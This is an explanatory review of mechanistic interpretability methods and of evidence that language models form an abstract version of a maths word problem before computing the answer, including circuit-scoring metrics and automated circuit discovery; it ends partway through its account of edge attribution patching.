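# Why the circuits behind abstraction and reasoning in language models are hard to pinpoint, and what finer-grained methods offer

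## Transformers, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Most of this work now concerns language models, which engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained model runs, so researchers have to recover it from the model's internal numbers.

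Researchers hope to find the *circuit* responsible for a given behaviour, meaning a small set of the model's parts and the connections between them. Experiments on short word problems suggest that some models first form an abstract version of the problem ("add these two numbers") and then compute the answer. Showing that a model follows these steps in this order is much easier than finding the circuit that carries them out.

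People want circuits mainly because a model's written output is an incomplete record of its computation. A model can answer without showing any working, or show working that omits a step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, hope that circuits will expose these unwritten reasoning steps. A circuit should also help predict a model's behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give the same answers on a test while one relies on a general method and the other on a shortcut. The difference may only show on unfamiliar inputs. People also hope to correct faults by changing the part of the model that causes them, but this is less certain. Barez and colleagues note that even a confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

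### From tokens to logits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A table assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. The residual stream is a running sum, with one vector per position, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture and describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

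Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. A head or a whole MLP block counts as one *component*.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three short vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. In "Sam has 5 apples and buys 3", a head at the last position might put most of its weight on "buys" and move information about the verb to "3". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes.

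An MLP block works on one position at a time. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h$ is the stream vector at that position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A *neuron* is one entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. MLP blocks often transform information or retrieve facts, while heads mostly route it, though this division of labour is a tendency and not a rule.

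After the last layer, the model rescales the stream vector at the final position and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the *logits*, one score per token, which the softmax function converts into probabilities for the next token.

### Why the model can be drawn as a graph

Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The layer adds the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP block:

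$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term is itself a sum with one part for each head. Applying the rule from the bottom of the model to the top gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right),$$

so the final vector is the original embedding plus one term for every component in the model. The input to any component halfway up is the same kind of sum, cut off earlier. Each earlier component therefore contributes its own term to it, and a researcher can alter that term and leave the others alone.

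A transformer can be treated as a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and the logits. An edge runs from one node to another when the output of the first is a term in the input of the second. Every component has an edge to every later component, however many layers lie between them, because its output stays in the residual stream until something else cancels it. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so its graph has about 11,600 edges, counting one per connected pair.

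The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. If a researcher deletes the output of one head, every later component receives a different input and may produce a different output. The model also rescales the stream before passing it to each component, by a factor that depends on the whole sum. Researchers usually treat that factor as a constant for a given input. Elhage and colleagues worked out the framework on models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they reported much less success in understanding MLP layers.

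### Features and circuits

An *activation* is any number or vector the model computes on a particular input, unlike its weights, which stay the same across inputs. A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations represent. For the token "dog", *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples.

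Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. For example, a vector $\phi$ might represent "this problem calls for addition". The inner product of $\phi$ with the residual stream then measures how strongly that property is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the stream should make the model more likely to perform addition. The direction need not align with any one neuron, and a model may represent more features than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

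The term "feature" has no agreed formal definition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts the nature of features among the most significant open questions in the field. Barez and colleagues require a feature to track a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour. They allow curved shapes as well as straight directions, since some representations do not fit a single line. In the looser sense, a feature is a property that the model represents, which has the advantage of leaving open whether the model uses it.

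In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the circuit one finds depends on the method, including how one defines the graph. The graph's nodes may be components, single neurons or features that a separate network has learned to pick out. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, whereas Makou and colleagues define their circuits without regard to position. A circuit can describe a whole task, averaged over many prompts, or the computation behind one answer to one prompt.

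Opinions also differ on how small a circuit has to be. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define circuits as minimal subgraphs, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest set of components. Some limit on size is necessary, because the entire model trivially reproduces all of its own behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a trade-off between size and performance, and find a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%.

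### Present, used, and by what steps

Suppose a researcher finds the operation "addition" in the residual stream. Whether the information is present, whether the model uses it to produce the answer, and what steps the model takes to do so are separate questions, and only the third requires identifying a circuit.

A model does not always use the information that can be read from its activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports on small transformers that process strings of brackets. The nesting depth, the distance in the parse tree, and the bracket that the model has to close next could all be read from the activations. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket awaiting closure made performance collapse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025)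 reports the reverse mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, even though the count was barely readable from them.

The standard tools are easiest to follow with an example. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, paired problems that differed only in the operation the story implied. A similar pair is "Sam has 5 apples and buys 3. The number Sam has now is" and the same text with "eats" in place of "buys". The correct answers are 8 and 2, and any difference in the model's output must come from the changed verb.

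**The logit lens** reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last. The researcher takes the stream $h_\ell$ at the final position, applies the model's final rescaling (LN) and unembedding, and gets a score for each token $t$:

$$\mathrm{logit}_\ell(t) = w_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell),$$

where $w_t$ is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. On the "buys" problem one would look for a layer where "+" or "add" pulls ahead of "−", and for a layer where "8" starts to climb. The method needs no training. It can only show what is expressible as a token, though, and it may miss information that early layers hold in a different form. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer, as *MicroLens* (2026) explains.

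**Probing** does involve training. The researcher runs the model on many addition and subtraction problems, stores the stream at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the operation from the stored vectors. High accuracy on new problems may mean that the operation is readable there, but if every addition problem contains "buys", the classifier can succeed by detecting the verb. A powerful classifier may also infer the operation from simpler information in the vectors. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing their accuracy with that on a control task with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

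Both methods show only whether information is present in the model, and finding out whether the model uses it requires interfering with the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that separates true statements from false ones and found that the features best aligned with the probe were not reliably those that drove the model's behaviour. Selecting features by both alignment and how active they were flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

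**Ablation** removes a unit's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. If zeroing one head in the "buys" run makes "8" less likely, the head matters, but the result doesn't show what it contributes. It could carry the verb, the fact that a number comes next, or the fact that the text is in English, and ablation removes all of these at once. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the rest of the model may never have received in training, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled.

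**Activation patching** is more selective, because it swaps in an activation from a closely matched input. It takes three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the "buys" problem, saving every activation.
2. A corrupted run on the "eats" problem.
3. A patched run on the "eats" problem, with one activation overwritten by its saved value from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "8" minus the logit of "2". The patching score then places the patched run between the other two:

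$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the clean behaviour in full. With some invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "8" | Logit of "2" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("buys") | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Corrupted ("eats") | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| Patched, head A | 11 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
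| Patched, head B | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

For head A the score is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so this one head restores three quarters of the effect of changing the verb. Head B gets the same score, but its patch only lowers the logit for "2" and leaves the logit for "8" no higher than in the corrupted run. Lowering "2" might be a real part of the mechanism, or the patch might just have damaged the model's preferred answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to other measures because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas the same change of 2 in a logit can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Scores can also fall below 0, when a patch moves the logit difference further in the wrong direction.

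Repeating the procedure at every layer and token position gives a map of scores, as in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters. Patching the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer gives a score of exactly 1 whatever the circuit, because the logits depend on nothing else. The layer where the scores begin to rise is more informative than that final score.

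A patch also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both problems contain 5 and 3, so the experiment can't show where the model handles the numbers. To study that, Cheng and colleagues kept the operation fixed and changed the operands, for instance to 11 and 7.

The direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a unit is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose two heads both bring the verb to the final position, and either one is enough. Restoring one of them in the "eats" run brings back "8". Corrupting one of them in the "buys" run changes nothing, because the other still brings the verb, so a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly dismiss both. If the model needs both heads, the results reverse.

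Even a full set of such scores doesn't show how the components connect. Suppose head A and an MLP block several layers later both score highly. The head might supply the block with the operation, or the two might raise "8" separately. *Path patching* can distinguish these cases. The researcher replaces head A's term only in the sum that the MLP block receives. If "8" recovers, the head affects it through the block. Each such test covers one edge between components, and the small 12-layer model described earlier has about 11,600 edges, even without splitting its MLP blocks into neurons.

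## The two-stage pattern and the evidence for it

The statement that a model abstracts first and computes second can mean at least four things. They form a rough ladder, because each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. *Dissociation*: turning a story into an expression and evaluating the expression are separate skills, and a model can be much better at one than at the other.
2. *Order*: within a single pass through the layers, information about the operation appears before the answer does.
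3. *Use*: the model relies on that information, so changing the operation inside the model changes the answer to match.
4. *Circuit*: a specified set of units and connections works out the operation, and another specified set computes the answer from it.

A model's answers alone can reveal a dissociation between the two stages. Finding their order requires a probe or the logit lens, and testing whether the model uses them requires an intervention such as patching. Cheng and colleagues provide the main evidence for the two-stage pattern, and their study bears on all three questions.

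### Two skills, tested separately

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, and the question is how much she earned. Cheng and colleagues turned each such problem into four tasks:

- **Original:** read the story and give the number, 10.
- **Arithmetic computation:** evaluate 12 × (50/60), with no story.
- **Numerical abstraction:** read the story and write the expression 12 × (50/60), without evaluating it.
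- **Symbolic abstraction:** read the story with $x$ and $y$ in place of the numbers, and write $x \times (y/60)$.

They gave these tasks to Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. SVAMP, a second benchmark, has single-operation problems, some of which include irrelevant numbers.

When the models had to answer GSM8K questions immediately, they made fewer errors writing the expression than evaluating it. They were still far from perfect at abstraction. Llama-3 8B got 45.7% of the symbolic versions right, and Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8%. Cheng and colleagues then let the models write out their reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*). The table gives the resulting gain in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points.

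| Task | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic computation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical abstraction | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic abstraction | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Chain of thought helps with the original task about as much as with pure arithmetic, but it helps little with symbolic abstraction in the two largest models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that wrong answers without chain of thought often come from failed arithmetic, and that people have been too quick to attribute them to faulty reasoning.

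Models do perform differently on abstraction and arithmetic, but which is harder depends on the problems. On SVAMP, even the 1B and 3B Llama models handled the arithmetic well, often better than the abstraction. Evaluating 5 − 3 is easier than working out the right expression from a problem that includes irrelevant numbers.

The GSM8K comparison also gives abstraction an advantage. A model writes 12 × (50/60) over several tokens and makes a full pass through its layers for each one, so it can build the expression piece by piece. In the arithmetic task, it must finish every step before it writes the answer, which may be a single token. Chain of thought lets the model spread the calculation over several tokens too, which may explain part of the large gain on arithmetic.

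### Inside a single pass

A model that can write an expression when asked may not form one when it computes a numerical answer. To test whether models do, Cheng and colleagues built 3,600 simpler problems from 1,200 templates, with one or two operations and numbers no larger than 50. They examined Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, and two Qwen2.5 models, always at the last token position before the answer.

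In Llama-3 8B, the logit lens shows that the attention output begins to favour tokens such as "+", "plus" and "add" around layers 13 and 14, where the gap between "+" and "−" also begins to depend on the problem. The operands appear at layers 15 and 16, also through attention. From about layer 18, the MLP blocks raise the logit of the answer.

Activation patching gave matching results. The scores began to rise at layer 13 for pairs of problems that differed in the operation. They rose at layers 15 and 16 for pairs that differed in the numbers, and the score for MLP outputs in those pairs peaked at layer 18.

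The Qwen models show the same order at different depths. In the 7B model, which has 28 layers, the operation appears at layers 18–20 and computation starts at layers 22–23. In the 14B model, which has 48 layers, the operation appears at layers 29–32 and computation starts at layer 36. The operation therefore appears about two thirds of the way up in both models, compared with just over 40% of the way up in Llama-3 8B.

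This establishes the order. For use, the most informative experiments copy a state between problems that have different operations *and* different numbers. Suppose the source problem is 5 + 3 and the receiving problem is 11 − 7, both told as stories. Cheng and colleagues copied the state at the last position from one layer of the source run into the same layer of the receiving run. The two-stage account predicts a different result at each depth:

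| Layer copied | What the state should contain | Answer it should favour |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | addition | 18, from 11 + 7 |
| 15–16 | addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | increasingly 8 |
| 18 | addition, 5 and 3 | 8, from 5 + 3 |

The answer 18 is correct for neither problem, and the model should produce it only if it combines the operation from one with the operands from the other. The probability of 18 began to rise at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell once the source's operands arrived at layer 15. The probability of 8 kept growing and levelled off at layer 18.

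In another version, the source problem is a story about $x$ and $y$ whose answer is "$x - y$", and the receiving problem is 5 + 3. The source problem has no numbers, so the patch cannot affect the answer by copying operands or a result. From layer 13 onwards, the patch made 2 more likely and 8 less likely, and at layer 15, 2 became more likely than 8. Patches from later layers worked less well, as one would expect, because by then the model is preparing to write "$x$" in the source run.

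The effect was nearly the same whether the two stories used the same template or unrelated ones. Symbolic multiplication and division problems could also flip the answer to an addition problem. So the model holds information about the operation in a form that does not depend on the particular story or numbers, and uses that information to produce the answer. It also holds this information before it writes any operator, since the first token of "$x - y$" is "$x$".

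Cheng and colleagues studied "critical layers" and do not claim to have found a circuit; they "leave detailed analysis of components to future work". Their patches cover only the last position and a single forward pass. Most of the evidence concerns one-operation problems, because Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of those with two operations, and they ran the two-operation analyses only on the Qwen models.

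### From layers to a mechanism

The claim that layers 13 and 14 contain an abstraction circuit and that a computation circuit starts at layer 18 depends on several more premises, some much weaker than others.

The weakest claim is that the model works out the operation in the layers where it appears. These measurements all show when the operation reaches the last position, but the model might have identified addition several layers earlier, at the token "buys", and kept that information there until an attention head copied it. This possibility fits Cheng and colleagues' description of attention as moving an inferred operator. Patching the whole residual stream makes the timing even harder to determine, since the stream accumulates the output of every earlier layer.

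Patching the question's own tokens helps somewhat. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, did this in Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, on multi-step problems in the style of GSM8K. They paired problems of equal length, one of which needed an extra operation, and replaced the states at every token of that problem's question with those from the other problem. The replacement had its full effect on the answer before layer 22, but only 0.21 of that effect remained by layer 36. So later positions read what they need from the question between those layers. The experiment still does not show when the abstraction happens, because replacing the question's states in an early layer amounts to replacing the question. That would have a full effect even if the model had not yet interpreted any of it.

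There is evidence that the last position does the calculating in plain arithmetic with no story. *All for One* (2025) describes a reduced version of the model's computation in which the other tokens do only general processing, such as encoding the numbers, and then briefly pass information to the last token. This reduced computation is enough for high accuracy on many arithmetic tasks. However, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) note in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that it fails on word problems and code. Word problems may therefore need processing at earlier positions that plain arithmetic does not.

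Another premise is that the transferred state is an abstract version of the problem. The patches from symbolic stories support this well, but the abstraction they demonstrate is small. In a one-operation problem, the state need only encode which of four operations to use. If the model subtracts the later number by default, a state that meant "subtract" would turn 5 + 3 into 2 just as well as one that meant "take the second quantity from the first". Multi-step problems need more structure, which is hard to probe for. Qu and Gomes could not train a probe for the whole plan, because many equivalent formulas solve the same problem and the model may be using any of them.

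Finally, a layer is too large to count as a mechanism. Each layer of Llama-3 8B has 32 attention heads and an MLP block with 14,336 neurons. Patching a layer's attention output changes the contributions of all 32 heads at once. A high score could come from one head doing everything, many heads each doing a little, or heads whose effects partly cancel out.

### Different mechanisms, same layers

Consider three ways in which a model could solve "Sam has 5 apples and eats 3".

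Early layers compute the operation, subtraction, at the token "eats". A head at layer 13 or 14 copies this to the last position, and other heads at layers 15 and 16 move 5 and 3 there. Neurons from layer 18 onwards respond to the combination of subtraction, 5 and 3, and raise the logit of "2".

Under *compute and select*, the operation and the numbers arrive in the same layers as before. The late MLP blocks then compute both the sum and the difference of any two numbers, in this case 5 + 3 and 5 − 3. The information about the operation only determines which result reaches the output.

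*Many cues.* Heads at layers 13 and 14 bring over cues from the story, such as "eats", "left" and "remain", and each late neuron responds to its own mixture of cues and numbers. No part of the model represents subtraction as such. The logit lens shows "−" because most of the cues are associated with subtraction.

All three would give an operator signal at layers 13–14, operands at layers 15–16 and an answer from layer 18. They would also all pass the cross-prompt test, because inserting the state from a symbolic subtraction story would give the relay its operation, switch the selector to the difference, or replace one set of clues with another.

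Finer experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the model computes both results and selects one, the activity of some late neurons should encode the difference, 2, even when the story calls for addition. If the model uses a single direction to represent subtraction, removing that direction at layer 14 should ruin subtraction in all stories, whereas a model that relies on many cues should lose only part of its accuracy. If the relay explanation is correct, patching only the token "eats" in an early layer should change the operation, and path patching should show that a few heads carry the effect to the last position. The model may also combine these mechanisms, since models seem to add by combining several partial calculations.

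### Narrowing the stages to heads and neurons

Two studies from 2026 examine the pattern at a finer level than layers. Qu and Gomes split it into four stages for Llama-3.3-70B: removing the details of the story (by layer 22), planning the operations (by layer 36), bringing in the numbers (at layer 40) and computing the answer (by layer 80). They criticise the earlier work for using synthetic one-step problems, and test multi-step problems with and without chain of thought.

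Their probes at the position just before the answer show the sequence. At layer 22, accuracy in detecting names and other words from the story falls from 0.78 to 0.53, near chance. At layer 40, accuracy for the operands jumps to 0.77, while accuracy for the final answer is still at chance and climbs to 0.93 at the last layer. In both Llama models, then, the operation is in place slightly before the halfway point and the operands arrive at about halfway.

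Qu and Gomes also looked for the attention heads responsible for planning. They added an irrelevant clause to each problem, found cases where the model wrongly used a number from it, and estimated how much each head in layers 23–36 pushed the model towards or away from that mistake. They found 163 heads that pushed towards it and 134 that pushed away. Removing all 297 cut accuracy on problems that the model normally solves from 100% to 2%, while removing the same number of random heads from other layers left it at 98%. Two annotators who did not know which heads had been removed read a sample of the failures. In 91% of them, they agreed that the model had understood the problem but chosen wrong operations or left some out. With the random heads removed, the figure was 10%.

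The planning heads clearly matter, and one would expect this kind of error if they plan the operations. But 297 heads is about a third of all the heads in those 14 layers, and the random heads came from outside those layers. Removing any third of the heads at this depth might do similar damage, so random heads from the same layers would have been a better control. Qu and Gomes also do not trace the connections between the 297 heads, or from them to the MLP blocks, so they have found candidate parts of a circuit but not yet the circuit.

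Naganna and colleagues studied the computation stage by giving Llama-3 8B the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems. From layer 19 onwards, close to where Cheng and colleagues saw computation begin, a probe at the last position could decode the answer more than half the time in all three formats. They then ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 upwards by their effect on the answer, and many of the top-ranked neurons were the same in every format.

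To test these shared neurons, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying the neurons that ranked in roughly the top 50 of their layer for every format corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. This shows that the shared neurons can deliver the right answer whatever the format. It is weaker evidence that the model calculates the answer the same way each time, because the model may already have found the answer in the successful run by the time these neurons are active, in which case the patch would only copy it over. The experiments also left attention and the layers below 16 intact, so they do not cover how the model gets from the story to the operation.

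### Abstract rules and written reasoning

If abstraction is a general stage of processing, it should also show up in problems without arithmetic. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with word patterns in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words, but both follow the rule ABBA. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third example.

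Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream. They trained it on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it could not succeed by recognising words. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and the identity of the last visible word became harder to recover at a similar depth. This is good evidence that the model represents the words first and the rule they follow later, though these are not the same two stages that this section describes. The probes used only 20 sequences per rule in each vocabulary.

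The reported pattern is broadly the same in five models from three families, but the position of the "middle" layers varies. The relevant layers come fairly early in Qwen3-4B, alternate with other kinds of layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and are spread widely in Gemma3-12B.

Zhang and colleagues also ran interventions. They scored attention heads by whether they seemed to combine information or preserve it, based on how the sizes of the heads' outputs varied together while the model solved GSM8K problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell faster when they removed the combining heads first than when they removed heads at random, and it fell least when they removed the preserving heads first. They also skipped whole layers, and skipping middle ones disturbed later layers most.

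These interventions show that the middle layers and certain heads are important for solving maths problems. For the word patterns, the evidence shows only the order in which the two stages occur. Zhang and colleagues never changed the model's representation of ABBA to see whether the model would continue the pattern differently, so their work doesn't show that the model uses that representation. They also acknowledge that the interventions "do not fully specify the algorithm implemented by the identified components". Research on *symbol abstraction heads*, which convert words into their roles in patterns like these, comes closer to identifying a circuit.

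When a model writes out its reasoning, the stages can fall at different points in the text as well as in different layers. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang et al., 2026) divides written solutions into eight operations, including extracting information from the problem, breaking it into subproblems, recalling a formula and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the passages, and its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 84.

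They then trained probes on the hidden states of three models to distinguish the operations. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random passage of the right type above a random passage of another type, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the probes averaged 0.937. A classifier given only the words scored 0.849, and one given only the passage's position in the solution scored 0.718. The wording contains much of the information needed to identify the operation, but the hidden states contain more. The operations were easiest to separate in the middle layers, where even common words such as "so" and "the" had different representations depending on the surrounding operation.

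The probes scored almost as well in passages with a factual error (0.955) as in error-free passages from the same failed solutions (0.971). A model can therefore represent that it is doing arithmetic while getting the arithmetic wrong. Cheng and colleagues found a similar dissociation in behaviour.

Jeong and colleagues ran one causal test. When they prevented the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the representation of the passage's operation became weaker, so the preceding text helps produce that representation. Their analysis, which they describe as "primarily diagnostic", shows that information about the operation is present, but they did not test whether the representation affects what the model writes next.

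The depth at which such structure is clearest also depends on what is being measured. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that the successive steps of written maths solutions became more separable with depth, whereas Jeong and colleagues found that types of operation were most separable in the middle layers. A model could easily represent "this is arithmetic" most clearly in one layer and "this is the third step" in another, so neither depth is where reasoning in general is located.

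## What it takes to identify a circuit

To claim that a set of heads and neurons is the circuit for the abstraction stage, a researcher has to list the units and their connections and show that they produce the behaviour. The basic experiment is to ablate everything outside the list and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The reverse experiment is to ablate only the listed parts.

### Scoring a circuit

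Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, $M \setminus C$ everything else, and $\emptyset$ the model with every unit ablated. Let $m$ measure the behaviour, for instance as an average logit difference over many prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define *faithfulness* as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Subtracting $m(\emptyset)$ removes whatever the model can score without information about the particular prompt. A perfect circuit scores 1. For *completeness*, they apply the same formula to the rest of the model,

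$$\frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

and here the ideal is 0, because nothing should work once the circuit is gone.

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.7 and the rest of the model alone 1.2. Faithfulness is (3.7 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.91, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.20. The circuit recovers 91% of the behaviour, but the rest of the model produces 20% of it. The two figures add to more than 1, which suggests that some of the behaviour can come from either the circuit or the rest of the model.

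Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is *sufficient* for the behaviour, and completeness tests whether it is *necessary*, though the names vary between papers. Makou and colleagues measure sufficiency as the accuracy of the circuit alone and necessity as the accuracy of the rest of the model. They use "faithfulness" for a distance between output distributions, so a lower faithfulness score is better.

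A high faithfulness score can be misleading. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that let a model learn from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label, while a set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out parts that reduce this margin, even though those parts belong to the mechanism.

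A poor circuit can also get a good completeness score, because removing any circuit that includes something the whole model depends on leaves a remainder that fails. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the remainder scored low whichever discovery method had chosen the circuit, although some of the circuits were much better than others. If a circuit and its remainder both score low, that only means neither works alone.

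Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a harder test. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). Their circuit of 26 attention heads kept 87% of the logit difference between the two names. They then required the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

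$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the model has a spare for something in $K$ that the circuit lacks, the model will keep working and the circuit will not.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small gaps, which made the circuit look complete. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found a counterexample with a gap of 3.09, close to the model's full logit difference of 3.56.

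*Minimality* asks whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. For each part $v$, Wang and colleagues look for a set $K$ of other parts such that

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because a part with a spare only matters once the spare is gone. Every head in their circuit made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

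This test has weaker and stronger versions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit may fail when it loses any single part yet still work after losing several. For example, one head might push the answer too high and another pull it back down. Removing both might leave the output unchanged, even though removing either one alone would spoil it. A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest parts of any valid circuit, so this cannot happen.

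### Searching for a circuit automatically

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. That is too many to choose among by hand for every new task, so researchers use algorithms that either delete edges one at a time or estimate the importance of all of them at once.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) deletes edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to imitate what researchers had been doing manually. It needs prompts that show the behaviour, corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$. It compares outputs with the KL divergence,

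$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is 0 when the distributions $p$ and $q$ over next tokens are the same and grows as they separate. The algorithm then works backwards through the graph:

1. Start with the whole graph as the current circuit $C$, and take the output node first.
2. Pick one edge $e$ that enters the node, and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted run.
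3. Run the model and measure how far its output now is from the full model's.
4. If $D(M \,\|\, C \setminus \{e\}) - D(M \,\|\, C) < \tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node towards the input.

Conmy and colleagues tried this on the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less well. The order of the tests can also affect the result, because each deletion changes the conditions for the next test. ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely.

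Running the model for every edge is slow. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients instead. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the clean and corrupted runs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the input to $v$. One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge.

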